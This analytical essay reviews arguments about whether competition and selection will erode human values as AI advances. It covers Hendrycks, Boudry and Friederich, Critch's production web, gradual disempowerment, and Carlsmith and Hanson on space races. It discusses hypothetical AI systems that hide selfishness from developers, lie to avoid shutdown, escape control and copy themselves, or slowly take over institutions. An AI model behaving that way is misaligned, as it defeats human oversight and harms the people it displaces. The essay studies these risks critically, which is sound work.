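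However, agents can gain at each other's expense even if the total stays the same, for example when one firm buys another or when a new copy replaces an old one on the same computer. In the model, the outcome depends on how far the rivals pull ahead, so such gains have the same effect as further doublings. The end of growth would therefore protect the remaining share only if property rights were secure. The model also treats c as unavoidable, although an agent that could postpone its enjoyment until growth was over might avoid it.

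Conflict could change the outcome. A group with 76 per cent of all resources might lose a war and keep nothing, or might win and take everything back. Bostrom expects theft to favour the rivals on balance, because they are more productive. But he doesn't think a war would necessarily eliminate the eudaemonic agents, since the two kinds of agent might not form opposing camps. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, and competing alliances would then bargain for members. Some eudaemonic agents could join the winning side on terms that protected them for ever. Plants competing for sunlight can't make such agreements, so results from ecology may not apply to these agents.

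### Selection among AI systems

In the story of the firms, the machines obey their owners, and selection acts on the owners. Hendrycks argues that selection will also act on the AI systems. He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to weaken safety measures, and as a result natural selection may dominate AI development. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

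He calls behaviour selfish when it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. The agent doesn't have to intend to be selfish. A lion that kills the cubs of other males has more offspring because the mothers become ready to mate again sooner, but the lion doesn't need to understand this.

Hendrycks gives several examples of how AI systems could develop in this direction. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options, so it will generally do better. A company can easily discard an AI that it can do without, but it will probably keep one that its daily operations depend on. An AI that only appears useful can also spread, as long as its users can't tell the difference.

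He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The later program AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games and was much stronger and more versatile, but its decisions were harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not foreseen. This history supports the claim that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is much weaker evidence that the systems have become more selfish.

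Hendrycks thinks humans would do badly in competition with such systems. Computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so a mind running at that speed would experience one second as about 11 days. He also doesn't expect the usual causes of altruism in nature to help. Animals make sacrifices for relatives, or for others who may return the favour. AI systems wouldn't be related to humans, and once they were better at everything, they would have little reason to want human favours.

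He does think the competition that makes value erosion possible also makes the most extreme kind of misoptimisation less likely. An AI obsessed with paperclips would compete poorly against rivals without that obsession.

The argument's weak point is its very broad definition of selfishness, which covers both a program that takes over a bookkeeper's job and a machine that lies to avoid being switched off. If every successful product that displaces somebody counts as selfish, selection favours selfish AI almost by definition. The alarming conclusion requires the narrower claim that selection will favour machines that resist human control.

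### Breeding and wild evolution

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, deny that this narrower claim follows. They agree that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from reproducing, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Evolution in the wild produces selfish animals because nobody chooses which ones reproduce, but when people choose, the result depends on what they want.

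Boudry and Friederich's test is therefore who controls the reproduction of AI systems. When they wrote, people decided which systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 had not produced GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They add that engineers can predict some of the effects of a change, copy ideas from competitors and redesign a system from scratch, whereas wild evolution mostly proceeds by small, undirected steps. They agree that the danger could be grave if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they escaped human control and began copying themselves.

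They don't claim that breeding makes AI safe, since some breeders wanted vicious dogs and an army might want lethal machines. They also don't deny that competition matters, but they argue that it can improve safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. In 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, and the security failures that the attack revealed contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would lower its standards, but it became one of the safest sources of energy. Regulation also pushed companies in both industries towards safety.

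Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its makers don't fully understand it. They reply that plant breeders knew nothing about DNA for most of history. Breeders' experiments sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but this ignorance didn't make the selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

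A sufficiently capable AI might hide its selfishness from the developers selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this presupposes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to an argument based on evolution alone, but selfishness could have another origin. If a proxy objective happened to reward an AI for staying in operation, training might give the AI some wish to survive. Developers who judged AIs only by their behaviour could then unintentionally favour those that hid this wish best. Boudry and Friederich don't rule out catastrophes from deception, but say such catastrophes wouldn't be Darwinian unless the selfishness built up over many generations.

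### How close AI is to wild evolution

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Experiments such as Tierra show what can happen in the second kind. Tierra is a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human selection. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* reports that such experiments have produced parasites, deception and arms races. The programs were isolated from the outside world, but the results show that software under blind selection can develop the traits that worry Hendrycks.

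The disagreement is about how close current AI development is to such conditions. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which software agents use a language model to produce new versions of themselves. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because the researchers chose the programming tests that decide which versions reproduce.

Müller and colleagues also object that when anyone can download and modify a model, no central party controls copying any longer. Boudry answers that dogs and crops never had a central breeder either. Thousands of people with different aims selected them, and this made them more varied. That seems right as long as the aims differ. If most users want the same thing, such as an AI that earns money, their separate choices could favor the same traits.

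Another objection is that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system escape. Boudry responds that chess computers have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are a poor test. Boudry and Friederich themselves observe that these programs don't understand what they are or how they affect the world, and that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that do.

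If AI systems began to reproduce in the wild, attempts to destroy them could make matters worse. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison but expects a long contest without a winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He thinks obedient AI systems would help hunt the feral ones.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer a published version of Boudry's criticisms by appealing to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. That may justify early action, but it doesn't establish how near the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become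 so capable of evolving that it requires special controls.

### When the breeders have to compete

The comparison with breeding is most reassuring when the people who choose an AI can see the traits that matter and are able to reject a dangerous system. Airline passengers know when planes crash, so an airline that neglects safety may lose customers. But a company may be unable to tell that its AI is misleading it. Or it may see the problem and use the system anyway, for fear that a rival will use it and take its customers.

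Hendrycks makes this last point in an appendix, where he writes that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If that pressure is strong enough, having a human make the final decision hardly matters. His argument is therefore strongest where competition is intense, dangerous traits are profitable or hard to detect, and no regulator can hold everyone to the same standard. It is also strong where AI systems copy themselves without supervision.

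Competition between firms does not necessarily produce machines that seek power for themselves. A firm gains nothing from an AI that refuses to be replaced or diverts money to its own ends, so owners have reason to select against these traits when they can detect them. Intense competition might mostly produce machines that serve their owners very well.

That would answer Hendrycks's worry about selfish machines, but it would not prevent value erosion, because the firms that gave up their orchestras already had perfectly obedient machines. An owner who employs people because work gives them a purpose, when machines could do the same work more cheaply, would fall behind competitors in the same way.

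## How institutions stop serving people when AI does their work

Today, a firm that wants to make money usually has to hire people, and a government that wants taxes and soldiers has to get them from its citizens. Being needed in this way protects people. If AI systems did this work, firms and governments could manage without people, who would then lose that protection. Values could erode this way even without machines that copy themselves or a population that evolves.

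### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how this could happen. In his story, software companies sell AI assistants that analyse a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage staff directly, and it replaces many managers, including some chief executives. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.

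Automated firms negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities form a network with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything. This network, which Critch calls the production web, needs nothing from companies outside it. One of its members develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

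People benefit at first, because goods become extremely cheap. But the firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are slow, which leaves regulators without the records they would have audited. Lawsuits fail because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are getting low prices. Even board members can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or only keeping it content. By the time everybody agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

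Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract more firms and boom. The stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated organisations win people over with free houses and begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year.

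The production web is Critch's main example of a robust agent-agnostic process, in which it matters little who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there whoever walks in front, and anyone who wanders off catches up. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going, because a firm that slows down loses business to its rivals. Critch therefore recommends reducing that pressure as well as building AI systems that refuse to displace people.

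Critch wrote all the versions to end the same way, so they illustrate his concept but don't show that a real economy would behave like this.

### Where would the resources go?

In the discussion that followed the essay, Christiano asked what happens to the firms' wealth. If each firm's AI were aligned with the firm's owners, the firm would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible. Competition might force it to reinvest nearly all its profits, but its owners would still own the result and could eventually spend it as they liked. Christiano couldn't see when an aligned firm would start using its resources against its owners' interests. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. If all the firms were heading for an outcome that no owner wanted, an aligned chief executive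 would tell the board and ask for help.

He also thought that caring about people would cost a firm very little. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99 per cent of their income and you save 95 per cent, your share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Under the growth model in the previous section, your share would fall by slightly less than a third.

Christiano concluded that the machines in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Critch's wording supports this, since he writes that the firms' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training tuned for productive business.

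Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition lowers it. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, which competition law may forbid. Small errors then compound. Critch illustrated this by noting that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

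Christiano replied that an AI that keeps a company's board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. If an AI could work unsupervised for years and still hand over the profits when its owners asked, the board would lose little by cancelling its meetings. Critch's story requires both that the AI goes wrong without frequent correction and that the correction is slow enough to put a firm at a disadvantage.

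Critch was also pessimistic because he thought bargains were easier to reach over a simple goal, such as more production, than over a complicated one, such as protecting human values. The parts of rival societies that care only about production might therefore cooperate better than the societies themselves. Christiano asked for an example. He didn't see why competition would favour an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors, since one that sold it would do better. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But that is ordinary trade, and it doesn't explain why the monopolies' owners couldn't make similar bargains themselves.

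Another researcher, Carl Shulman, argued that very few parties would have to agree to a slowdown. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. Their governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than the threat of human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If honest AI advisers told them that everyone, including the leaders, was going to die, they could force a slowdown. Shulman accepted that this might change if AI allowed small firms or countries to match the great powers.

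Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that, within this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a takeover by a single agent at 3 per cent at most.

Christiano's position holds only if owners can keep control of their machines without giving up much, or if they notice the danger while a few powerful parties can still stop it together. Critch has to assume that owners lose control in steps too small to prompt negotiations, and that once they see the danger, they can't enforce an agreement. He must also explain why their AI systems, which are good at negotiating everything else, would be so bad at helping with this agreement.

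### Why institutions have needed people

Even if Christiano is right, aligned firms protect only their owners. Most people live mainly on wages, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that much of their influence comes from being useful. The paper calls an economy, state or culture "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want. People maintain this alignment partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need human labour and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

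In the economy, people mostly make things for other people. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US output, and workers have received about 60 per cent of that output for over a century. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want your money, and you have money because someone wants your work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks, but AI might take over those as well. People who expected this would have less reason to train for the threatened jobs, which would speed up the replacement of workers. Wages might give little warning. In the paper's simplified model, they rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

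Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps living on investments or state payments, but control less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could still be a catastrophic loss of value if it were permanent, because machines would use most of the world's resources for purposes that no person cares about.

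States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would have less reason to educate those citizens or fear their protests. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was.

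Culture has depended on people to remember it and pass it on. A belief could harm its believers and still survive, but one that ruined whole communities tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can also create and spread ideas, an idea could survive without any human believers, and this limit on how much harm it could do would no longer apply.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotional and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text became training data for later models. People then found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and because people did most of the spreading, the case is only weak evidence that ideas could spread without people.

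### How losing one check weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a harmful economy can influence a healthy state, and a harmful state can influence its voters, so neither the state nor voters will necessarily correct the harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same with much larger profits.

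Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes. If the state also regulated AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they learned about the state itself. Giving voters more control would help only if AI hadn't already shaped their opinions.

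*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. The paper claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but its reference for this is a 2014 book chapter, which can't cover the decade since. If the three institutions are as closely linked as Kulveit and colleagues believe, it may not matter much which one fails first.

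### Would anyone stay in control?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that most people could lose their influence, but he doubts that everyone would. When machines do all the work, the income goes to their owners, who by default are people. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could make so many copies of them that wages would fall to the cost of running a copy. Governments could also tax those wages. Human owners would still pay for most culture, so their tastes would shape it. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to stay in control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it.

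Davidson therefore sees the thesis mainly as a useful account of how power could become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite alignment being solved. His argument is strong against the claim that nobody would be left in control, but it does little to reassure people who own almost nothing.

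Defenders of the thesis ask whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state in general, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and other officials and citizens would fight that.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that ownership is a safe source of power. They cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so this looks more like a loss of relative power than ruin. Shareholders today can also buy into new industries more easily than a landowner could in 1800.

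Davidson built a stronger version of the thesis himself and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they have some pointless preferences, and people who indulge these preferences get ahead of people who don't. To justify this, people come to believe that machines have rights, or that nobody should judge an AI for wanting to make paperclips. Companies sell these people systems that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. A sensible minority keeps investing with human purposes in mind, but it shrinks because its members dislike the AI business and start fewer companies.

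This version would avoid Christiano's objection, which assumes that owners want to keep the proceeds for human purposes. Here, owners could still coordinate, but fewer and fewer of them see any reason to.

Davidson also argues that a slow danger leaves time to study it and respond, with help from powerful AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why governments might waste that time. They would rush to rescue a visibly collapsing industry while people's share in economic decisions shrank too slowly to become an emergency. But governments can act without an emergency, as many pension systems do by planning decades ahead.

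### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. He criticises Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, and that of Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they treat technology as the main cause of events and neglect conflict, organised movements and people's ability to notice what is happening to them. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Beliefs about AI could also change events before the technology does, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

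He is right that a smooth decline without opposition is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, and argue that automated surveillance and policing would make it less effective. People can resist most effectively while employers and armies still need them, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they object early enough. An upheaval could also make matters worse if frightened governments responded by automating their armies faster.

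### Oil states and formal models

Rentier states are the closest thing to a historical test. Their governments get their income from oil or other rents, so they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use such states to show that governments listen less to people they don't need. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to give their citizens free schooling and health care.

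The Gulf states suggest that people can lose political influence, or never gain it, and still live comfortably. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state's earlier institutions also matter. None of these countries fully tests the thesis, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) offers a simple mathematical model. It defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to humans, and assumes that the human wage w falls exponentially as machines do a larger share L of the work:

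w = w₀e^(−λL)

Here w₀ is the starting wage and λ sets how fast it falls. Human power then collapses as machines take over, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that wages fall. The definition of power also ignores income from property, so a billionaire living on dividends would count as powerless. The model therefore can't be used to answer Davidson's objection, which is about who owns the machines.

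*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on machines doesn't make disempowerment permanent by itself, since people might be able to replace the machines or take back their tasks.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people could lose that ability. Delegating gives them less practice, which makes them need to delegate more. The paper cites a finding that doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to examine patients' bowels detected 21 per cent fewer precancerous growths once the AI was removed. In the model, human skill is stable until the AI's capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses. The modelled recovery takes longer than the period most institutions plan for. Occasional AI failures help because they force people to practise.

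The threshold comes from the model's equations, so nobody can yet say which real systems would cross it. The model also covers skill but not ownership or political power, which can let a person control a machine without being able to do its job. Its suggested remedy is to require people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, which, in the model, preserves most of their skill. If unaided work were slower or more expensive, a firm that did this voluntarily would lose business to rivals that didn't, so the rule would have to apply to all firms.

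## Whether good values are a handicap in competition

If machines can do the same work more cheaply, human labour is a handicap, but human values may not be. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things people value. When parents hire a guard to watch over their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Today one person often fills all three roles, because many people work for their own welfare.

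Carlsmith thinks AI will eventually leave biological humans uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. People could still get what they want if each had an AI assistant that earned money, fought off threats and brought back resources for its owner. He calls this picture strange, and doubts that values separate so cleanly from the ability to pursue them. But even if every AI served its owner perfectly, an owner with good values might lose because of those values, for instance if they ruled out a tactic that a rival was willing to use.

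### Races that everyone would like to stop

Some competition destroys value without favouring anyone. In an arms race, two countries each build weapons to match the other's and end up no safer, though both would have preferred to spend the money on something else. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, meaning all the participants are worse off than they would be under another arrangement open to them.

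Suppose two civilisations are settling 100 empty galaxies, and racing uses up 40 per cent of whatever the racer claims. If neither races, each claims 50 galaxies and can use all of them. If only one races, it claims 90 and has 54 left, while the other gets 10. If both race, each claims 50 and has 30 left. Each civilisation does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would have more if they agreed not to race than if they both raced.

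In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how such a race might go over many generations. Colonists launch probes, which he calls seeds, towards stars. A seed that arrives starts a colony, which gathers resources and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so whoever lands there first keeps it. The colonies act independently, and their values vary or can change. Under these assumptions, the frontier will eventually belong to the colonists who sustain the highest possible average speed.

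The frontier advances at a speed of x/T, where x is the distance from one colony to the next and T is the time between their landings. Each colony founds R/(CA) new ones on average, where R is the resources it can put into seeds when it launches, C is the resources needed for each seed, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the trip. Frontier colonists maximize x/T while keeping R/(CA) at 1 or more. If R/(CA) were 2, some colonists could launch a little earlier, with fewer resources, and still increase in number while pulling ahead of the rest. Their descendants would become the new frontier, and the same thing would happen again until each colony founded only one other on average. A colony might use everything it had to launch a million seeds and lose all but one.

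Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up with the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. He presents his assumptions as reasonable, though not the only reasonable ones, and leaves coordination between colonies to later research.

In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg calculated how many resources a race to settle space would need to burn. If a civilisation makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their speed is c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. With f at 27 per cent, the probes travel at 96 per cent of the speed of light. The mass of one solar system would then be enough to send 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of a million billion stars. At still higher speeds, collisions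 with dust and gas become more destructive, so extra energy soon stops helping. Sandberg concludes that even very fast settlement need not waste a significant share of the universe's resources. His probes also make fewer, longer jumps than Hanson's, so selection has fewer generations in which to act.

A wasteful race is still possible. Rivals who had all reached the speed limit might launch enormous numbers of spare probes to improve their odds. Sandberg also warns that groups far apart can't enforce agreements on one another, so settlers who leave without good rules could cause major waste. By his figures, using resources too early instead of waiting for the far future could reduce the value gained by a factor of 10³⁰.

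So any agreement would have to come before the settlers leave. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, similarly argues that the character of future colonists depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such agreements, because everyone wants the waste to stop and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

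### Copying a rival's strategy

Good values could also lose in a competition that wastes nothing. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) describes the condition under which they wouldn't. For anything an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans of similar size must be able to do something equivalent and gain about as much. The influence must be flexible, meaning that its holders can later use it for whatever they decide they want.

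The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

The case for the assumption is that agents with very different goals need the same things first. Someone who wants to fill the world with happy lives and a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips both need energy, factories and protection from attack. They can behave identically until the competition is over and differ only in how they then use the resources they have gained. Retention, the share of resources aimed at good values that is still aimed at them after the competition ends, would then be close to 100 per cent. In the growth model described earlier, eudaemonic agents fall behind because they spend resources on what they value before the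 competition is over.

Shulman applies this reasoning to space. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill star systems with happy people, and another that only wants to spread. The first could spread at nearly full speed until it reached the most distant galaxies it could, and only then start creating happy lives. Its probes would need extra instructions for that final stage. But every probe already needs an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, so the instructions might add only a billionth to its data. Shulman suggests they might slow a probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days' travel. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference.

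The universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond a few billion light years are moving away too fast for anyone to reach. The race to claim stars would therefore end long before a difference of a trillionth mattered. Such a difference would eventually decide the race if there were infinite space full of unclaimed stars.

Ordinary people might compete less skilfully than Shulman's probes. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected that people make mistakes that a rival AI would exploit. Dai argued that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that just pursues a goal, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the AI would choose the strategy. The owner would only ask it to make money and keep that money under the owner's control.

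Dai suspected that Christiano was imagining an AI with narrow instructions when arguing that it was safe, and one with broad instructions when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow instructions were for steps in training, and that the finished AI would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources were useful. As in his debate with Critch, his argument depends on owners keeping control of such an AI.

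They also discussed people who care mainly about the near future. Such people will put less effort into influencing the distant future, so AI systems that care about it may gain a larger share of that influence. Christiano expected this to be a single loss, not one that keeps growing. Dai pointed out that a single loss could still be very large, and that these people might have cared more about the distant future if they had thought about it longer. Christiano shared this worry, especially about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

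### Rivals that only want to grow

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. He calls such agents "locusts", though in the discussion after his talk he regretted that the word made them sound like pests and suggested "power maximizer" instead. Such an agent, on reaching a galaxy, might burn nearly all of it to get to the next one slightly sooner. Someone who wants happy lives can copy this strategy only by burning the places where people would have lived. A paperclip maximiser has the same problem, because it needs the matter for paperclips.

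Bargaining with a power-maximiser doesn't solve the problem. In the example with 100 galaxies, two civilisations that agree not to race save 20 galaxies each, and both have a use for them. A power-maximiser would use a galaxy only as fuel for further growth, so an agreement to slow down would take away the only thing it wants and give it nothing in return. It might accept a border if war would slow it down more, but it would still burn everything on its own side. It would also build weapons for their own sake, so its neighbours might have to keep arming themselves for as long as it did.

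Hanson's model shows how a race that everyone initially wants to stop could become impossible to stop by bargaining. The first colonists may have plans for the stars they reach, and would welcome a deal. But selection at the frontier favours colonists who put speed above everything else, and after enough generations there may be no colonists left there who would accept one.

How much power-maximisers benefit depends on how much speed they can gain by burning resources. Shulman points out that agents with good values would also burn resources at first, as long as this increased the total they could eventually use. An early lead is valuable because many stars are still unclaimed. Later there is less to win, so agents with good values would stop, while power-maximisers would go on burning whole systems for tiny gains. If Sandberg is right about dust and radiation, the gains would already be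 small by then.

A group can also lose by hurrying. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group, which would need about 360 years to fly there directly, collects resources from nearby stars first and arrives after 214 years. The richer group could have won by doing the same. In general, Sandberg finds that the group that starts with more resources wins unless a rival surprises it. This suggests that good values would be fairly safe if most resources served them at the start.

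Sandberg's analysis assumes that nobody can profitably seize a star system that others have settled, because the defenders could destroy its resources before surrendering them. This threat should deter a power-maximiser that wants to own more, but Sandberg notes that it wouldn't stop an invader with some other goal, such as destroying the resources.

Power-maximisers may never exist. Carlsmith admits that he can pick whichever rival makes his point, and that this is slightly unfair. Good values would probably be at a disadvantage against some possible rival, but only rivals that actually arise can do harm. He still expects some pressure towards power-maximising, because people and machines that come to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that see it only as a means. Designers could also create partial power-maximisers by accident, by rewarding a means as though it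 were an end.

### Scruples, weak points and persuasion

Most of Carlsmith's other examples don't require such an unusual rival. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most effective strategy might depend on suffering or tyranny, so good agents who copied it would create what they wanted to prevent. Carlsmith thinks people draw too much comfort from the success of liberal democracies. The evidence spans about a hundred years and covers only a few of the political systems that might be possible.

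Scruples can also help an agent compete. If others can check that an agent keeps its promises, they have a reason to prefer it as a partner. Honesty is likely to be the greatest handicap where a single betrayal can win the whole contest, because the cheat then doesn't need future partners.

People who want to protect biological humans also have more to defend. A rival made entirely of machines could release a deadly virus without endangering itself, or threaten to do so to extract concessions. Protecting people from such attacks might take only a small share of the world's resources, in which case the handicap would be small.

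Good values could also lose out through persuasion. If some other values are easier to spread, people could keep all their property but change their minds about what to do with it. This is roughly what happens in Davidson's scenario, where people come to share the pointless preferences of machines.

Carlsmith also suggests that agents may gain by being less careful. An agent that never asks whether its methods cause suffering saves the time it would take to find out, even if the answer would have changed its mind. A commenter under Carlsmith's talk adds that a rush to launch space probes could put anyone who wants to think first at a disadvantage. By Shulman's reasoning, a year's delay would hardly affect who reached the most distant galaxies, because chance would matter more over billions of years. But it could easily decide who got the nearest stars, which would supply energy for going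 further.

### Whether successors keep their makers' values

An agent that postpones pursuing its goals must still have them when the competition ends. It may redesign itself or build successors many times before then, and each time it must check that the new version wants the same things. An agent that is content for any successor to have power can skip these checks, so it can adopt better designs sooner, copy itself more freely and learn things that might change its values. Competition may therefore favour agents that care less about what their successors value, even if all the agents are equally clever and patient.

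There is some historical support for this. Several countries founded colonies that broke away, became very influential, and spread part of the founders' culture. Today's most powerful societies also aren't the ones that most strictly control what their members think. This evidence is weak, because those societies may owe their power to other things, such as trade.

The advantage of carelessness is also limited, because an agent that doesn't care what its successors want may well produce careful ones. Defenders of the argument accept this and expect competition to favour an intermediate level of stability. They expect less stability near unclaimed territory or new technology, where speed is most valuable and new designs are hardest to check. One of them thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely.

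Shulman gives a reason to expect more stability. Computers can compare several copies of the same data and use error-correcting codes to repair damage, so harmful mutations would be far rarer than in living things. A probe could carry the same instructions for billions of years.

That is a good answer to accidental change, but a redesigned successor is changed deliberately. If a machine's goals were in a separate file, it could copy the file exactly into a new design, but the new design might interpret it differently. The goals of today's AI systems aren't in a separate file, so developers can copy a system perfectly but can't prove that an improved version has the same goals.

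An agent could avoid this problem by leaving exact copies of an old, trusted design in charge and improving only its tools, but it would give up the advantages of a better mind. That disadvantage would stop growing once nobody could find better designs, a stage that Hanson considers plausible and assumes in his model. Careless agents would therefore gain the most during the rapid improvement before that stage.

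The starting share matters a great deal during this period. Suppose that, in the growth model, checks slow careful agents' growth by 10 per cent for 20 doublings. If these agents start with 99 per cent of all resources, they still have 96 per cent at the end. If they start with half, they end with 20 per cent.

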